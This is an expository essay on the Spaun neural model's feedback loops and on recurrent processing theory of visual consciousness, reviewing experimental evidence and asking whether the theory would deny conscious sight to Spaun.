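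Moving the entries back is a simple case of circular correlation, the operation Spaun uses to undo the binding. It returns the right digit plus some interference from the rest of the list. This interference decreases with longer vectors and more neurons, and increases with longer lists. The same operation can also find the position of a given digit. In one run, Spaun was shown the list 8, 6, 9, 4, 7 and asked where the 6 was, and it correctly drew a 2.

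The stored list is always one vector of the same length. Adding a fifth digit changes the activity of the neurons already holding the other four instead of using a separate set.

By this stage Spaun has discarded most of the visual detail. Before binding a digit to its position, it replaces the visual semantic pointer with a concept, so every handwritten 2 it recognises becomes the same vector, TWO. The stored list does not record whether the original 2 had a loop or a slant, and Spaun writes the recalled digit in its default handwriting. In the copying task, memory keeps the visual pointer instead, but the pointer does not return to IT.

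### Why Spaun remembers the ends of a list best

People usually recall the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones (the primacy and recency effects). Spaun shows the same pattern. Eliasmith and colleagues ran the model 40 times for each list length from four to seven digits and compared its accuracy with human results at every position. For 17 of the 22 positions, the human average fell within the model's 95% confidence interval. The human study reported only averages, so the comparison does not show whether Spaun varies as much as people do.

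Spaun's list memory builds on an earlier model by Choo. A draft chapter of Eliasmith's book on the architecture, *Biological cognition*, describes it as two integrators side by side, one representing cortical memory and the other hippocampal memory. One setting represents the extra rehearsal people give early items, and another makes the cortical memory fade. Early items benefit from rehearsal and late items have had less time to fade, while middle items get less of either advantage.

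Choo did not choose these settings to fit the recall curves. The rate of fading, for instance, came from an experiment in which people who waited 15 seconds without rehearsing remembered about 65% of what they could recall immediately.

But rehearsal and fading alone did not reproduce the human pattern. The model failed both when the group computed the equations directly, without neurons, and when they rescaled the stored vector to a constant length after each step. It worked only with simulated neurons, whose limited firing rates compress large values more than small ones. The chapter calls this a main reason for the match. If so, Spaun's humanlike errors depend on the limits of its neurons as well as on the loop.

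For Spaun 2.0, Choo reports better accuracy on the working memory task and on the two tasks that require inferring a rule.

### How the basal ganglia choose a route

The basal ganglia switch Spaun from storing a list to recalling it by applying rules of the form "if these areas contain X, send Y to that area".

Another draft chapter from the same book, also titled *Biological cognition*, traces the loop in detail:

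1. Areas of the cortex send their current contents to the basal ganglia. The connection weights compare these contents with the "if" part of every rule and give each rule a score.
2. The scores reach two input areas, the striatum and the subthalamic nucleus. The striatum inhibits the output area, called the internal globus pallidus, separately for each rule. The subthalamic nucleus excites the whole output area.
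3. Output neurons normally keep the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, from passing signals on. Those for the highest-scoring rule fall silent.
4. The thalamus is then free to send the "then" part of that rule to the cortex, where it changes what an area contains or opens a route between areas.
5. The cortex now has different contents, and the rules get new scores.

The chapter gives an example with three rules that score 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. The subthalamic nucleus adds half of each score to every output, for a total of 0.8. The striatum subtracts each rule's own score, leaving 0.5, 0 and 0.3. Only the output for the rule that scored 0.8 is silent, so the thalamus carries out that rule.

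With other scores, the circuit might select several rules or none. Another area, the external globus pallidus, corrects for this by sending signals back to the subthalamic nucleus and on to the output area, which makes a smaller loop within the basal ganglia. Eliasmith explains that the striatum has two kinds of neuron, which have different dopamine receptors and connect to different parts of the globus pallidus.

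In a simulation of this circuit, selection took about 14 ms when one rule was clearly ahead and 38 ms when two had almost the same score. In recordings from rats, output neurons stopped firing 14 to 17 ms after a comparable input.

The chapter also shows why the connection from vision to memory needs a gate. One small model recites the alphabet with 25 rules, such as "if working memory contains A, set it to B", and each new letter triggers the rule for the next. When the modellers connected vision directly to memory and left a picture of a B in view, the picture kept resetting the memory to B, and the model never reached C.

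### Gates after vision, but none inside it

Spaun's rules for recognising a digit show where its gates are. When the visual output matches the letter A, Spaun prepares for a new task, then routes the next visual output to the memory that holds the task number. After an opening bracket, Spaun routes visual output to general working memory through the stage that turns visual pointers into concepts. If the task number is 1, Spaun responds to a question mark by sending the contents of working memory to the motor system.

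In each of these rules, vision provides a condition or the information to be routed. None of the rules sends anything to the visual areas or changes how V1, V2 and V4 process an image. Eliasmith likewise describes the basal ganglia as changing the flow of information between the model's subsystems. The 2012 paper lists the visual hierarchy separately from those subsystems.

The same laboratory also modelled gates inside the visual cortex. According to the draft chapter on control, Bruce Bobier's model explains some aspects of visual attention by routing information through the visual areas. Spaun's attention is fixed, so it does not appear to include this model.

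If the published descriptions are complete, Spaun's current task affects how it processes a digit only after IT, the last of its visual areas. The same handwritten 2 should produce the same activity from V1 to IT, apart from noise, whether Spaun is about to copy it, name it or count from it.

### Counting in a loop

Counting combines memory with action selection. To add 4 and 3, Spaun stores the current number, 4, in one memory and the number of steps required, 3, in another. A third memory records the steps taken so far. The basal ganglia repeatedly select a rule that increases both the current number and the step count by one. When the step count matches the number required, Spaun draws the current number, 7.

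Spaun takes about 419 ms per step, so it counts for roughly 1.3 seconds to do this sum. People counting silently take 344 ± 135 ms per step, so Spaun is slower than average but within the normal range.

Action selection probably accounts for only a small part of the 419 ms that a counting step takes. Even a close decision in the simulated basal ganglia takes 38 ms. A step may need more than one selection, but much of the time probably goes into moving new values into memories, where they must overcome the activity already circulating.

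The picture of the 3 disappears before the counting begins, and Spaun is never shown the 5 or the 6 that it counts through on the way to 7. It represents them only as concepts in memory.

### Rewards, the arm and the drawing

In the reinforcement learning task, the experimenter shows Spaun a 1 for a reward or a 0 for no reward after each choice. A dopamine signal then adjusts the connections from the cortex to the basal ganglia, so that a rewarded choice becomes more likely. Unlike the other loops, which keep information in ongoing activity, this one stores it in connection weights until later rewards change it.

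This loop returns to V1 only through the outside world. Spaun's choice affects which digit the experimenter shows next, and that digit enters the eye as a new image. The choice does not change how V1 processes the image that led to it.

Spaun's motor system guides the arm through a series of target points. A controller of this kind normally needs feedback on the arm's position, so there is probably a loop between the arm and the motor areas, although the main published accounts of Spaun do not describe one. The case for a loop is stronger in Spaun 2.0, which adapts to unfamiliar forces and so needs some signal of movement error.

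Spaun gets no visual input from what it draws. Eliasmith describes its eye as staring at a screen, while the arm draws on a separate surface. If Spaun drew an untidy 4 that looked like a 9, its visual system could not detect the mistake.

The table lists these loops and whether they return to the visual areas. "None described" means that the published accounts mention no such connection.

| Loop | What enters | What circulates | How long it lasts | Return to V1, V2, V4 or IT |
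|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Concepts bound to positions, the current task, or a visual pointer when copying | The stored vector | Seconds, with some drift | None described |
| Cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus and back | The contents of cortical areas, including the output of vision | Scores for the rules, then the effect of the selected rule | About 14 to 38 ms per selection, repeated throughout a task | None described; the gates come after IT |
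| Subthalamic nucleus and external globus pallidus | Scores for the rules | A signal that keeps selection working when scores are all high or all low | As long as the basal ganglia are selecting | None described |
| Counting | A starting number and a number of steps | The current number and the steps taken | About 419 ms per step, until the count is complete | None described |
| Reward | A picture of a 1 or a 0 | A dopamine signal that changes later choices | Until later rewards change the weights | Only through the next picture |
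| Arm control | Target points and probably the arm's position | Corrections to the movement | Probably as long as the arm is moving | None; Spaun does not see its drawing |

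## What recurrent processing theory claims and how it has been tested

None of Spaun's known loops runs through its visual areas, where recurrent processing theory requires one. Lamme's contribution to Mudrik and colleagues presents the theory as a generalisation from experiments. In these, visual areas exchanged signals in both directions when monkeys or people saw something, but the feedforward sweep often passed through the same areas even when they missed it. Lamme also proposes that this exchange is enough for an experience, even one that the person cannot report. That proposal is much harder to test than the generalisation.

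### Four stages of vision

Lamme classifies visual processing by how far the signals travel and by whether any of them come back. Attention largely determines how far they travel. Combining the two distinctions gives four stages:

| | Signals stay in the visual areas | Signals reach the frontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward only | Stage 1: picks out features such as colour, motion and shape, and categories such as faces. Unconscious | Stage 2: prepares actions. Unconscious |
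| Recurrent | Stage 3: groups features into objects and separates them from the background. Phenomenally conscious | Stage 4: makes the result available for memory and report. Phenomenally and access conscious |

According to Lamme, signals can reach the frontal cortex, which is involved in planning and self-control, without the person seeing anything. His evidence includes an experiment by van Gaal and colleagues (2008), in which stimuli that people could not see still activated frontal regions and triggered the process that holds back a response. So in Lamme's scheme, processing can be deep without being conscious, and vice versa.

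The stages overlap in time, since local feedback can be under way in V1 while the feedforward sweep is still on its way to the frontal cortex. In people, signals take about 60 ms to get from the eye to the cortex and roughly 15 ms more to get from V1 to V2, so feedback to V1 cannot begin before about 75 ms. Michel and Doerig, who give these figures in *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness* (2021), report that researchers usually place local recurrence between 100 and 150 ms after an image appears. Estimates of when the sweep reaches the frontal cortex range from about 150 ms, in the philosopher Kozuch's *A new low*, to 200 ms, in Lamme's latest summary. According to a review by Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly, *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* (2014), attention signals from frontal and parietal areas reach the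 early visual areas after 150 ms at the earliest, and usually after 200 to 300 ms.

Lamme disagrees with most rival theorists about Stage 3. A supporter of global neuronal workspace theory would call this stage preconscious, because the brain has not yet broadcast the information. A higher-order theorist would call it unconscious, because nothing yet represents or monitors the visual state.

Most of Lamme's examples of recurrence involve feedback, though lateral connections count too. But the theory does not apply to every loop. Kozuch adds that the rest of the brain must be in a suitable state, with certain kinds of activity in the brain stem, for example. Michel and Doerig mention intact connections between the cortex and the thalamus, and note that supporters of local theories would not expect a piece of brain tissue kept alive in a bottle to have experiences. Nobody has a complete list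 of these background conditions. Without one, it is hard to say how the theory applies outside a normal brain, or whether it implies that a very small network with a loop is conscious.

### What the returning signals are for

Two V1 neurons that respond to non-overlapping patches of the scene can both connect to a neuron in a higher area whose patch covers theirs. If that neuron sends signals back to both, each V1 neuron's activity depends partly on what is in the other's patch. According to Wyatte and colleagues, this can strengthen the response to all parts of an object relative to the background, so that the object stands out as one surface.

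Kanizsa figures show the effect clearly. In one, four black discs, each with a quarter cut out, sit at the corners of an imaginary square. Most people see a bright square with sharp edges, though the page between the discs is blank. Some V1 neurons respond to these missing edges. Their response begins about 100 ms after the figure appears, slightly later than their response to a real edge in the same place. This delay is consistent with feedback from an area that has detected the larger shape.

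More direct evidence that higher areas affect lower ones comes from cooling part of a monkey's brain, which temporarily silences it. When Hupé and colleagues cooled V5, an area specialised for motion, neurons in V1, V2 and V3 responded much more weakly to moving bars, especially faint ones. The experiment showed that backward connections influence how early areas respond, but it did not measure awareness.

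Lamme connects grouping with what conscious sight is like. The brain has perhaps 30 or 40 visual areas, each handling different information, yet a person sees one scene in which an object's colour, shape and movement belong together. In *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, Lamme concludes that the brain can extract features and categorise objects even when a stimulus is invisible, but organising the features into a whole seems to require the recurrent processing that accompanies visible stimuli. On this view, experience is unified because local recurrence organises the features into a whole.

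Lamme draws a related argument from illusions. Knowing that the square in a Kanizsa figure is not there does not make it disappear. Lamme thinks this is a problem for theories that place consciousness in widespread exchange with the frontal cortex, because that exchange should let knowledge correct perception. The argument is not decisive, since a workspace could broadcast the visual areas' output without being able to change it.

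Lamme also appeals to how much people seem to see at once. Someone who views an array of objects twice usually fails to notice that one has changed. But people do much better if a cue shown between the two views points to the object's position, so they must have kept a detailed record of the first array until the second replaced it. Lamme therefore attributes the usual failure to memory rather than sight. A critic can accept that the record was detailed but deny that all of it was conscious. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* (2008) describes such a reply by Dehaene and colleagues, who argue that people can look into any detail when they want to and mistake this ability for already experiencing all the details.

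These arguments make it plausible that recurrence helps determine what people see, but they leave open whether it is enough to make them see anything. A workspace theorist can agree that visual areas group the features but hold that the result stays preconscious until it is broadcast. Lamme recognises this difficulty and describes the dispute as "almost a matter of taste", depending on which criterion for consciousness one adopts.

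### Two phases of activity in monkey V1

The theory grew out of recordings from V1 in monkeys looking at textures made of short lines. A square stood out from the background because its lines had a different slant. The researchers arranged the pictures so that the small patch of the screen a neuron responded to contained the same lines whether it lay on the square or on the background. Any difference in the neuron's response must then have come from the context.

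V1 neurons first responded at about 40 ms, and this early activity was the same whether a neuron's patch lay on the square or on the background. At around 80 to 100 ms, neurons with patches on the square began to respond more strongly than those with patches on the background. Lamme and colleagues interpret the early activity as the feedforward sweep and the late difference as a sign of recurrent processing.

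Lamme and colleagues (1998) found that V1 neurons in anaesthetised monkeys still responded selectively to the slant of a line, but the late difference between their responses to the square and to the background disappeared. Lamme takes this as evidence that the feedforward sweep can run normally in an unconscious animal.

Masking had a similar effect in awake monkeys. In masking, a second image, the mask, replaces or covers a stimulus so soon after it appears that the viewer fails to see it. Lamme and colleagues trained monkeys to find the square and then varied the delay before the mask. When the delay was so short that the monkeys, judging by their performance, could not see the square, the late V1 signal was absent but the early response remained.

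Anaesthesia affects the whole brain, and a mask changes what is on the screen, so either could alter V1 activity for reasons unrelated to awareness. Supèr and colleagues (2001) avoided both problems by comparing trials in which the monkey looked towards a square with trials in which the same square appeared but the monkey failed to respond. The early response was similar in both, but the late signal appeared only when the monkey found the square.

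Another result from the same experiment is harder to interpret. Some trials contained no square, and the monkey had to keep its eyes still. When the researchers included more of these trials, the monkey became more cautious about reporting a square, and the late signal then sometimes appeared when the monkey did not respond. Lamme accepts that this looks at first like recurrence without awareness, which would refute the claim that recurrence is enough for awareness. But Lamme argues that the extra empty trials changed the monkey's willingness to respond without changing its experience.

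That reply is reasonable, since caution can change what an animal reports without changing what it sees. But it makes the original comparison less informative, because the monkey might also have had experiences it didn't report in some of the trials without a late signal.

The evidence from anaesthesia is also less clear-cut than Lamme's summary suggests. Wyatte and colleagues cite recordings in which Roland and colleagues found local feedback in anaesthetised animals. A supporter of the theory could reply that this was not the right kind of recurrence, or that anaesthesia removes some background condition. Either reply implies that feedback alone is not enough for consciousness, so supporters would need to specify what else is required.

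### Masking in people

Fahrenfort and colleagues (2007) looked for the same two phases in people. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Volunteers tried to detect a square defined by texture, sometimes followed by a mask. With the mask, accuracy fell to chance. The higher visual areas still became active early, but the later signals that the researchers associated with feedback were missing.

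Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, locates activity somewhat more precisely than EEG. According to Wyatte and colleagues, Boehler and colleagues combined MEG with masking and found that V1 activity changed between 100 and 120 ms on trials when people recognised the target. This was about 27 ms after V1 first responded and about 11 ms after higher visual areas responded, so signals had time to reach those areas and return. The change occurred regardless of where people were directing their attention. A separate effect of attention appeared only after 250 to 300 ms.

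Lamme proposes that the mask hides the target by arriving in V1 just as feedback about the target is returning there. The mask and the feedback do not match, and the exchange between the areas breaks down. An experiment by Ro and colleagues fits this idea. They disrupted the early visual areas with a magnetic pulse 100 to 140 ms after the mask, and people could see the target that the mask would otherwise have hidden. The pulse may have spared the recurrent processing of the target by stopping that of the mask.

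Some models instead explain masking through inhibitory connections within an area, which suppress the target before feedback plays any role. Michel and Doerig think that models without feedback between areas account for masking at least as well. The recordings show that masking reduces late activity in early visual areas, but they do not by themselves show that losing this activity makes the target invisible.

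In two later experiments, Fahrenfort and colleagues tried to connect feedback more closely with what people see. In one, the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, became active even when people could not see the face they were shown. When they did see it, there were also signs of exchange between this region and lower visual areas, which the researchers inferred from synchronised EEG signals and correlated activity in brain scans.

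The other, published in 2017, compared masking with the attentional blink, in which people searching a rapid stream of images miss a second target for about half a second after finding the first. The researchers showed people Kanizsa figures and tried to read from the EEG both the contrast of the discs, which the sweep can register, and whether the discs formed an illusory shape, which requires combining them. They could read the contrast in every condition. Masking disrupted the signal for the illusory shape, but the attentional blink did not.

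On Lamme's view, people in the attentional blink experienced the shape but could not attend to or report it, whereas masking prevented the experience. A workspace theorist can accept the same measurements and describe the shape during the blink as processed but not yet conscious. The experiment separates local recurrence from reporting quite well, but it cannot determine which of the two is consciousness.

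The same ambiguity affects work on inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected while concentrating on something else. Lamme describes an experiment in which people watched a stream of letters and reported any white vowels. Squares sometimes appeared in the textured background. Half the volunteers said afterwards that they had not seen the squares, but EEG, MEG and brain scans showed recurrent activity in their visual areas. Lamme suggests that these volunteers may have seen the squares and forgotten them. If they had not seen the squares, recurrence would not be sufficient for seeing.

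Masking also makes people worse at the task. In Mudrik and colleagues, Stephen Fleming, who defends higher-order theories, argues that experiments should compare cases in which performance is equal but awareness differs. Otherwise, a brain signal might reflect how well the brain processes the stimulus and have no special connection with experience. This objection applies to much of the evidence for recurrent processing, including Fahrenfort's 2007 experiment and the comparison of successful and failed trials in monkeys.

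### Interrupting the loop with magnetic pulses

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a brief magnetic pulse to stimulate or disrupt part of the brain from outside the head. Because researchers choose when to deliver the pulse, they can test whether activity at a particular moment is needed for seeing, instead of only recording activity that accompanies seeing.

Kozuch regards an experiment by Pascual-Leone and Walsh (2001) as the leading evidence for the theory. A magnetic pulse over V5 usually makes a person see a moving streak of light that isn't there, called a phosphene. The researchers followed this pulse with another over V1. When the second pulse came about 25 ms after the first, people did not see the streak.

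The order of the pulses matters because the first activates V5 directly, so V5 can respond without a signal from V1. If disrupting V1 afterwards still abolishes the streak, activity in V5 cannot have been enough, and the obvious explanation is that V5 has to send a signal back to V1. However, seeing a streak of light produced by a magnet is very different from ordinary sight. The result also doesn't show whether the loop between V5 and V1 is the experience or only strengthens the signal enough to reach other areas needed for the experience.

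The evidence from real images is harder to interpret, because a pulse over V1 can interrupt signals on the way up as well as on the way back. In 1989, Amassian and colleagues prevented people from seeing a stimulus by disrupting the visual cortex 80 to 100 ms after the stimulus appeared. Koivisto and colleagues found that pulses over V1 and V2 between 90 and 210 ms made people worse at deciding whether a picture contained an animal, and also reduced how clearly they saw it. Camprodon and colleagues found that pulses over V1 impaired performance in two separate periods, around 100 and 220 ms. Wyatte and colleagues attribute the earlier effect to local feedback and the later one to attention.

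Kozuch thinks a pulse at 80 to 100 ms is probably too late to affect the feedforward sweep, but some of the sweep may arrive late, especially from low-contrast parts of an image. *Feedforward and quick recurrent processes in early visual cortex* (2012) proposes that what researchers had treated as a single period contains feedforward signals first and recurrent signals later. If so, a pulse at about 100 ms does not affect only the recurrent loop.

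In *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness* (2020), Allen, Viola and colleagues tried to separate feedforward from recurrent processing with pulses at several times. Fifty people completed the experiment, each doing 1,920 trials over 8 to 12 hours. On half the trials, an arrow pointing left or right appeared for 20 ms among flickering bars. A quarter of the trials showed a different shape, and a quarter showed nothing. After each trial, people said whether they had seen the arrow, whether they had seen anything at all, and which way the arrow had pointed, guessing if necessary.

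The researchers scored conscious detection as the rate of correct reports of an arrow minus the rate of false ones. They also measured "unseen" discrimination, which was how often people got the arrow's direction right after denying that they had seen anything. They adjusted the arrow's faintness for each person so that the conscious detection score was about 0.5 without effective stimulation.

In half the blocks, every trial included a pulse over the visual cortex at 110 ms. On four out of five trials, the researchers added another pulse. An early pulse, at 30 or 70 ms, should mainly disturb the feedforward sweep, and a late pulse, at 150 or 190 ms, should mainly disturb recurrent processing. In the remaining blocks, they turned the coil so that hardly any of the magnetic field entered the head.

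If unconscious vision depends on the sweep and conscious vision on recurrence, early pulses should do more harm to unseen discrimination and late ones more harm to conscious detection. The results matched only the first half of this prediction:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Conscious detection, pulse at 110 ms alone | Fell by 0.08 |
| Unseen discrimination, pulse at 110 ms alone | 65% correct, above the 50% expected from guessing but below the level without effective stimulation |
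| Unseen discrimination, early or late pulse added | Early pulses did more harm; the evidence was clear only when comparing 30 ms with 190 ms |
| Conscious detection, early or late pulse added | Early pulses lowered the score by 0.06 more than late ones; strong evidence |
| Willingness to report seeing something | Late pulses raised it, whether or not an arrow was there |

Allen and colleagues suggest that the early phase has more to do with perceiving and the later one with deciding what to report. The change in willingness to report came from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence for this interpretation than the effects on detection.

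The experiment also included a measure of phenomenal consciousness. Block had predicted that experience without access would accompany recurrent processing, so Allen and colleagues counted trials on which people said they had seen the arrow but got its direction wrong. Late pulses did not reduce these trials any more than early ones did. The measure is debatable, since people who answered this way might have experienced the arrow without access to its direction, or might only have guessed that something was there.

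A supporter of Lamme can answer much of this. Recurrent processing needs a signal to work on, so a pulse that weakens the feedforward sweep at 30 ms also weakens the recurrence that follows. The pulse at 110 ms, in the middle of the usual estimate for local recurrence, may have left little for a later pulse to disrupt. Allen and colleagues acknowledge both limits on the design. The results do challenge the simpler idea that conscious and unconscious vision occupy successive periods, so that a well-timed pulse could remove one without affecting the other.

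### Seeing without feedback, and feedback without seeing

Tsuchiya and van Boxtel, in *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010), doubt that it is either. They argue that people may consciously perceive the gist of a scene, such as whether it is a beach or a street, through feedforward processing alone. They also cite recordings of recurrent processing in the visual cortex while an object was invisible to the subject.

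Lamme agrees that the feedforward sweep can extract the gist of a scene, but denies that this makes the gist conscious. Recognition speed cannot settle the disagreement, because the sweep might provide the answer within 150 ms while the experience begins later, with the recurrent processing that normally follows. To show that feedback is unnecessary, researchers would need a case in which people consciously saw the gist without feedback.

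The invisible objects are a more direct problem for the claim that recurrent processing is sufficient for experience. Defenders of that claim have to say either that the subject experienced the object but couldn't report it, or that the recurrence was too weak or of the wrong kind. Lamme's arguments about attention and memory make the first answer more plausible for a square in the background than for an object that people are trying and failing to see.

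Dehaene, who defends workspace theory in Mudrik and colleagues, cites another monkey experiment as evidence against local theories. It came from the group of Pieter Roelfsema, Lamme's co-author in 2000. Van Vugt and colleagues (2018) showed monkeys a dot so faint that they sometimes missed it, and recorded from V1, V4 and the prefrontal cortex. V1 and V4 responded strongly whether or not the monkeys reported the dot. Activity in prefrontal neurons surged suddenly when the monkeys reported a dot, even on trials without one.

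Dehaene concludes that activity in V1 and V4 cannot be the basis of conscious perception. His argument is good against the view that activity of any kind in the visual areas is enough. It is weaker against Lamme's theory, which depends on the exchange of signals between areas, because strong responses in V1 and V4 could come from the feedforward sweep. The surge on trials without a dot is also ambiguous. The monkey may have had a false impression of a dot, or the neurons may have reflected its decision to report one.

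Lamme (2006) raises the further possibility that visibility depends on how long neurons in higher areas stay active, and that the recurrent loop is just the usual way of prolonging their activity. The longer face-selective neurons stay active, the more visible a masked face tends to be. Lamme proposes testing this by blocking feedback to V1 while recording from face-selective neurons in IT. If the neurons stayed active without feedback and the subject still saw the face, the recurrent loop would not be necessary. The work discussed here includes no decisive version of this experiment, and most existing comparisons change both the feedback and the duration of the activity.

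According to *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement*, the evidence that recurrence may be necessary for conscious vision is strong, but it is unclear how anyone could show that it is sufficient. If a person's denial of an experience does not count as evidence against it, recurrent processing may be the only remaining sign of that experience. Lamme proposes judging the theory by how well it explains the unity and richness of sight, as well as by how well it fits people's reports. This allows the theory to be criticized, but it does not provide a separate measure of unreported experience.

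### When a later image changes what people see

Michel and Doerig ask what happens when people look directly at a simple stimulus, which avoids cases of inattention. Their examples are postdictive effects, in which a later stimulus changes how people perceive an earlier one. If a red disc appears for 20 ms and a green one follows immediately in the same place, people see a single yellow disc rather than red followed by green.

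Lamme's theory can accommodate this brief effect without much difficulty. The feedforward sweep could register red and green unconsciously, and recurrent processing could combine them before an experience begins at around 100 ms. Other postdictive effects last much longer.

One series of experiments used verniers, pairs of vertical lines, one above the other and slightly out of line. If two verniers with opposite offsets follow each other quickly, people see a single vernier with an intermediate offset. Scharnowski and colleagues (2009) applied magnetic pulses to the visual cortex after the first vernier appeared. Early pulses made the second vernier's offset dominate, while later ones, up to 370 ms, made the first dominate. The brain must still have been holding separate information about the two verniers for such late pulses to have this effect.

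Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues (2019) found a longer effect without magnetic pulses. They showed observers a sequence of vertical bars that looked like a moving stream. If only the first bar had an offset, observers saw the offset carried along the stream, although the later bars were straight. When a later bar had a different offset, they saw a single combined offset and could not report either original. The offsets combined at delays of up to 290 ms for all observers and up to 450 ms for half of them. Adding the second offset reduced accuracy in reporting the first from about 75% to chance. Telling observers exactly where the offsets were and asking them to look for each one did not help.

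Local recurrence normally begins well before 450 ms. If this recurrence is enough for an experience, people should experience the first offset before the second appears, but they report only the combined offset.

Lamme could say that the observers did experience the first offset but were unable to report it. Michel and Doerig think this reply would weaken the theory too much. The observers were paying attention to an easy stimulus and knew what to look for, so neither inattention nor an overloaded memory explains their failure to report it. If reports can be that unreliable, it is hard to use reports in masking and TMS experiments as evidence that recurrence makes the difference between seeing and not seeing.

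These experiments did not measure feedback, so defenders of the theory could instead argue that the brain might store the first offset without the kind of recurrence Lamme has in mind, and start that recurrence only after combining the offsets. But the feedforward sweep ends long before 450 ms, so something else would have to preserve the information. Defenders would also have to give up the idea that an experience reliably begins 100 to 150 ms after a stimulus.

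### Kozuch's revision

Kozuch defends the theory by first stating it more exactly. The initial version covers simple visual properties, such as brightness, colour, shape and motion. In this version, a person is conscious of such a property if and only if the brain represents it in a recurrent loop between V1 and a higher area, such as V5 for motion or V4 for colour.

Recurrent processing theory combines two claims, and evidence against one need not count against the other. The Processing Claim is that conscious vision requires recurrence, and the Locational Claim is that the recurrent loop has to include V1. Kozuch considers reports that people with V1 damage can, in rare circumstances, have visual experiences. Such cases would count against the Locational Claim, but the Processing Claim could survive if a loop between other visual areas can sometimes substitute for one that includes V1.

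Cases of V1 damage usually support both claims. Kozuch explains that in blindsight, mid-level areas such as V5 still receive signals through routes that bypass V1, which lets patients guess correctly, but the usual loop cannot occur without V1. Blind people whose V1 is intact are also more likely to keep having phosphenes or visual hallucinations than those blinded by V1 damage.

Kozuch changes the starting version so that the higher area in the loop is a mid-level one. V2 probably has to take part as well, because it has more connections to the later visual areas than V1 does, and because magnetic pulses over V2 between 44 and 104 ms can prevent people from seeing a stimulus. Kozuch leaves aside the experience of recognising something as, for example, a dog, which would depend on IT. IT has no direct connection with V1, so a loop for recognition might run between IT and the mid-level areas.

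Kozuch reviews the evidence from brain scans, brain damage and perceptual experiments, including Michel and Doerig's challenge, and concludes that none of it requires abandoning a local theory, on which activity in visual areas can be enough for visual consciousness. Some of the evidence calls for amendments, and Kozuch accepts that the result may no longer count as Lamme's theory, as long as it is still local. The rival theories also have problems. If the prefrontal cortex were essential, damage to it should impair conscious sight more than it seems to.

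The revision makes the theory easier to test because it specifies which areas must be involved for which properties. It does less to support the claim that recurrent processing in the visual areas is sufficient for consciousness. As Kozuch points out, some versions of workspace theory also require recurrence in the visual areas, and treat the frontal and parietal network as a router for what those areas produce. Most of the evidence from masking and stimulation fits these versions equally well.

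### Evidence from 2025

Supporters of rival theories have begun to design experiments together and agree in advance on what each theory predicts. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, *Nature*, 2025) reports one such test. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of cause-and-effect structure, which its supporters expect to find mainly towards the back of the brain. The consortium used MEG, brain scans and electrodes implanted in patients' brains to study 256 people as they looked at pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols. Each picture stayed in view for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

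The results contradicted some predictions of both theories. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible, but the consortium did not find this. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture disappeared, but this was mostly missing. The prefrontal cortex also carried little information about some features that people could plainly see. Activity in parts of the visual cortex did last as long as the picture was visible.

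The experiment tested two other theories, not recurrent processing theory, and it did not block feedback or compare seen with unseen pictures. The lasting visual activity fits Lamme's view that vision does not need continuous support from the frontal cortex, but lasting activity is not necessarily recurrent. The missing synchrony may be a problem for the theory, because if an experience consists in exchange between visual areas, some exchange should continue for as long as the experience does. But Lamme's theory does not require that exchange to take the form of sustained synchrony, so the result does not clearly contradict it.

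Mudrik and colleagues (2025) ask what would challenge each theory, without adding a new experiment. Workspace theorists say that their theory would be challenged if someone experienced two incompatible things at the same moment. The entry for recurrent processing theory gives no comparable finding. It instead lists the theory's departure from treating introspection and report as the best evidence of experience. The paper also cites a survey by Yaron and colleagues (2022), who could predict which theory a study would support from its methods alone. In tests of local recurrence, one such choice of method is whether to treat "I didn't see it" as evidence of no experience, which researchers have to decide before they record anything from V1.

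## How the theory would classify Spaun's perception

The case against conscious sight in Spaun has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Seeing is conscious only if sensory areas exchange signals in both directions.
2. Spaun's sensory areas do not exchange signals in both directions.
3. So Spaun's seeing is not conscious.

The argument is valid, so rejecting the conclusion means rejecting a premise. The philosopher David Chalmers considers an argument of the same form about language models in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023). Almost all of them are feedforward, so they seem to have the wrong architecture for consciousness if it requires recurrence. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing AI consciousness, uses Lamme's theory to predict that a purely feedforward network stays unconscious however capable it becomes.

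Lamme does not appear to have written about Spaun, so the verdicts here are inferences from the theory and from published descriptions of the model. Eliasmith seems to have said little about the matter either. His 2023 talk on Spaun does not mention consciousness. He discussed on a podcast whether AI can ever be truly conscious, but the University of Waterloo's notice, *Chris Eliasmith featured on the "Street Talk" podcast* (2023), does not give his answer.

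He has said more about seeing. In Popular Science's *Meet Spaun, The Most Complex Simulated Brain Ever*, he complained that other large brain simulations "don't see, they don't remember, they don't recognize objects", because their activity is not connected to behaviour. This implies that Spaun does see, in the sense that images guide what it does. The argument's conclusion uses "seeing" in the same sense.

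### Testing the premises

The premise about conscious seeing relies only on Lamme's claim that recurrence is necessary. Some of the best-known objections to his theory concern his other claim, that recurrence is sufficient. For example, recurrent activity while someone views an object they don't consciously see is evidence against sufficiency, but it is compatible with the premise. Tsuchiya and van Boxtel's suggestion that people consciously see the gist of a scene without feedback is more relevant because it challenges necessity. If people can consciously see the gist of a beach without feedback, they might also be able to see a large, clear 2 that way.

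Evidence from human brains also may not apply to other systems. Masking and magnetic pulses interrupt a loop that a brain normally relies on, so experiments with them do not show what would happen in a system that was built without the loop and did its job another way. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) report a related worry from the philosopher Jonathan Birch that evidence from humans may show that a process is sufficient for consciousness in us without showing how far its conditions can be relaxed. It is similarly uncertain whether a process that is necessary for consciousness in humans is necessary in other systems.

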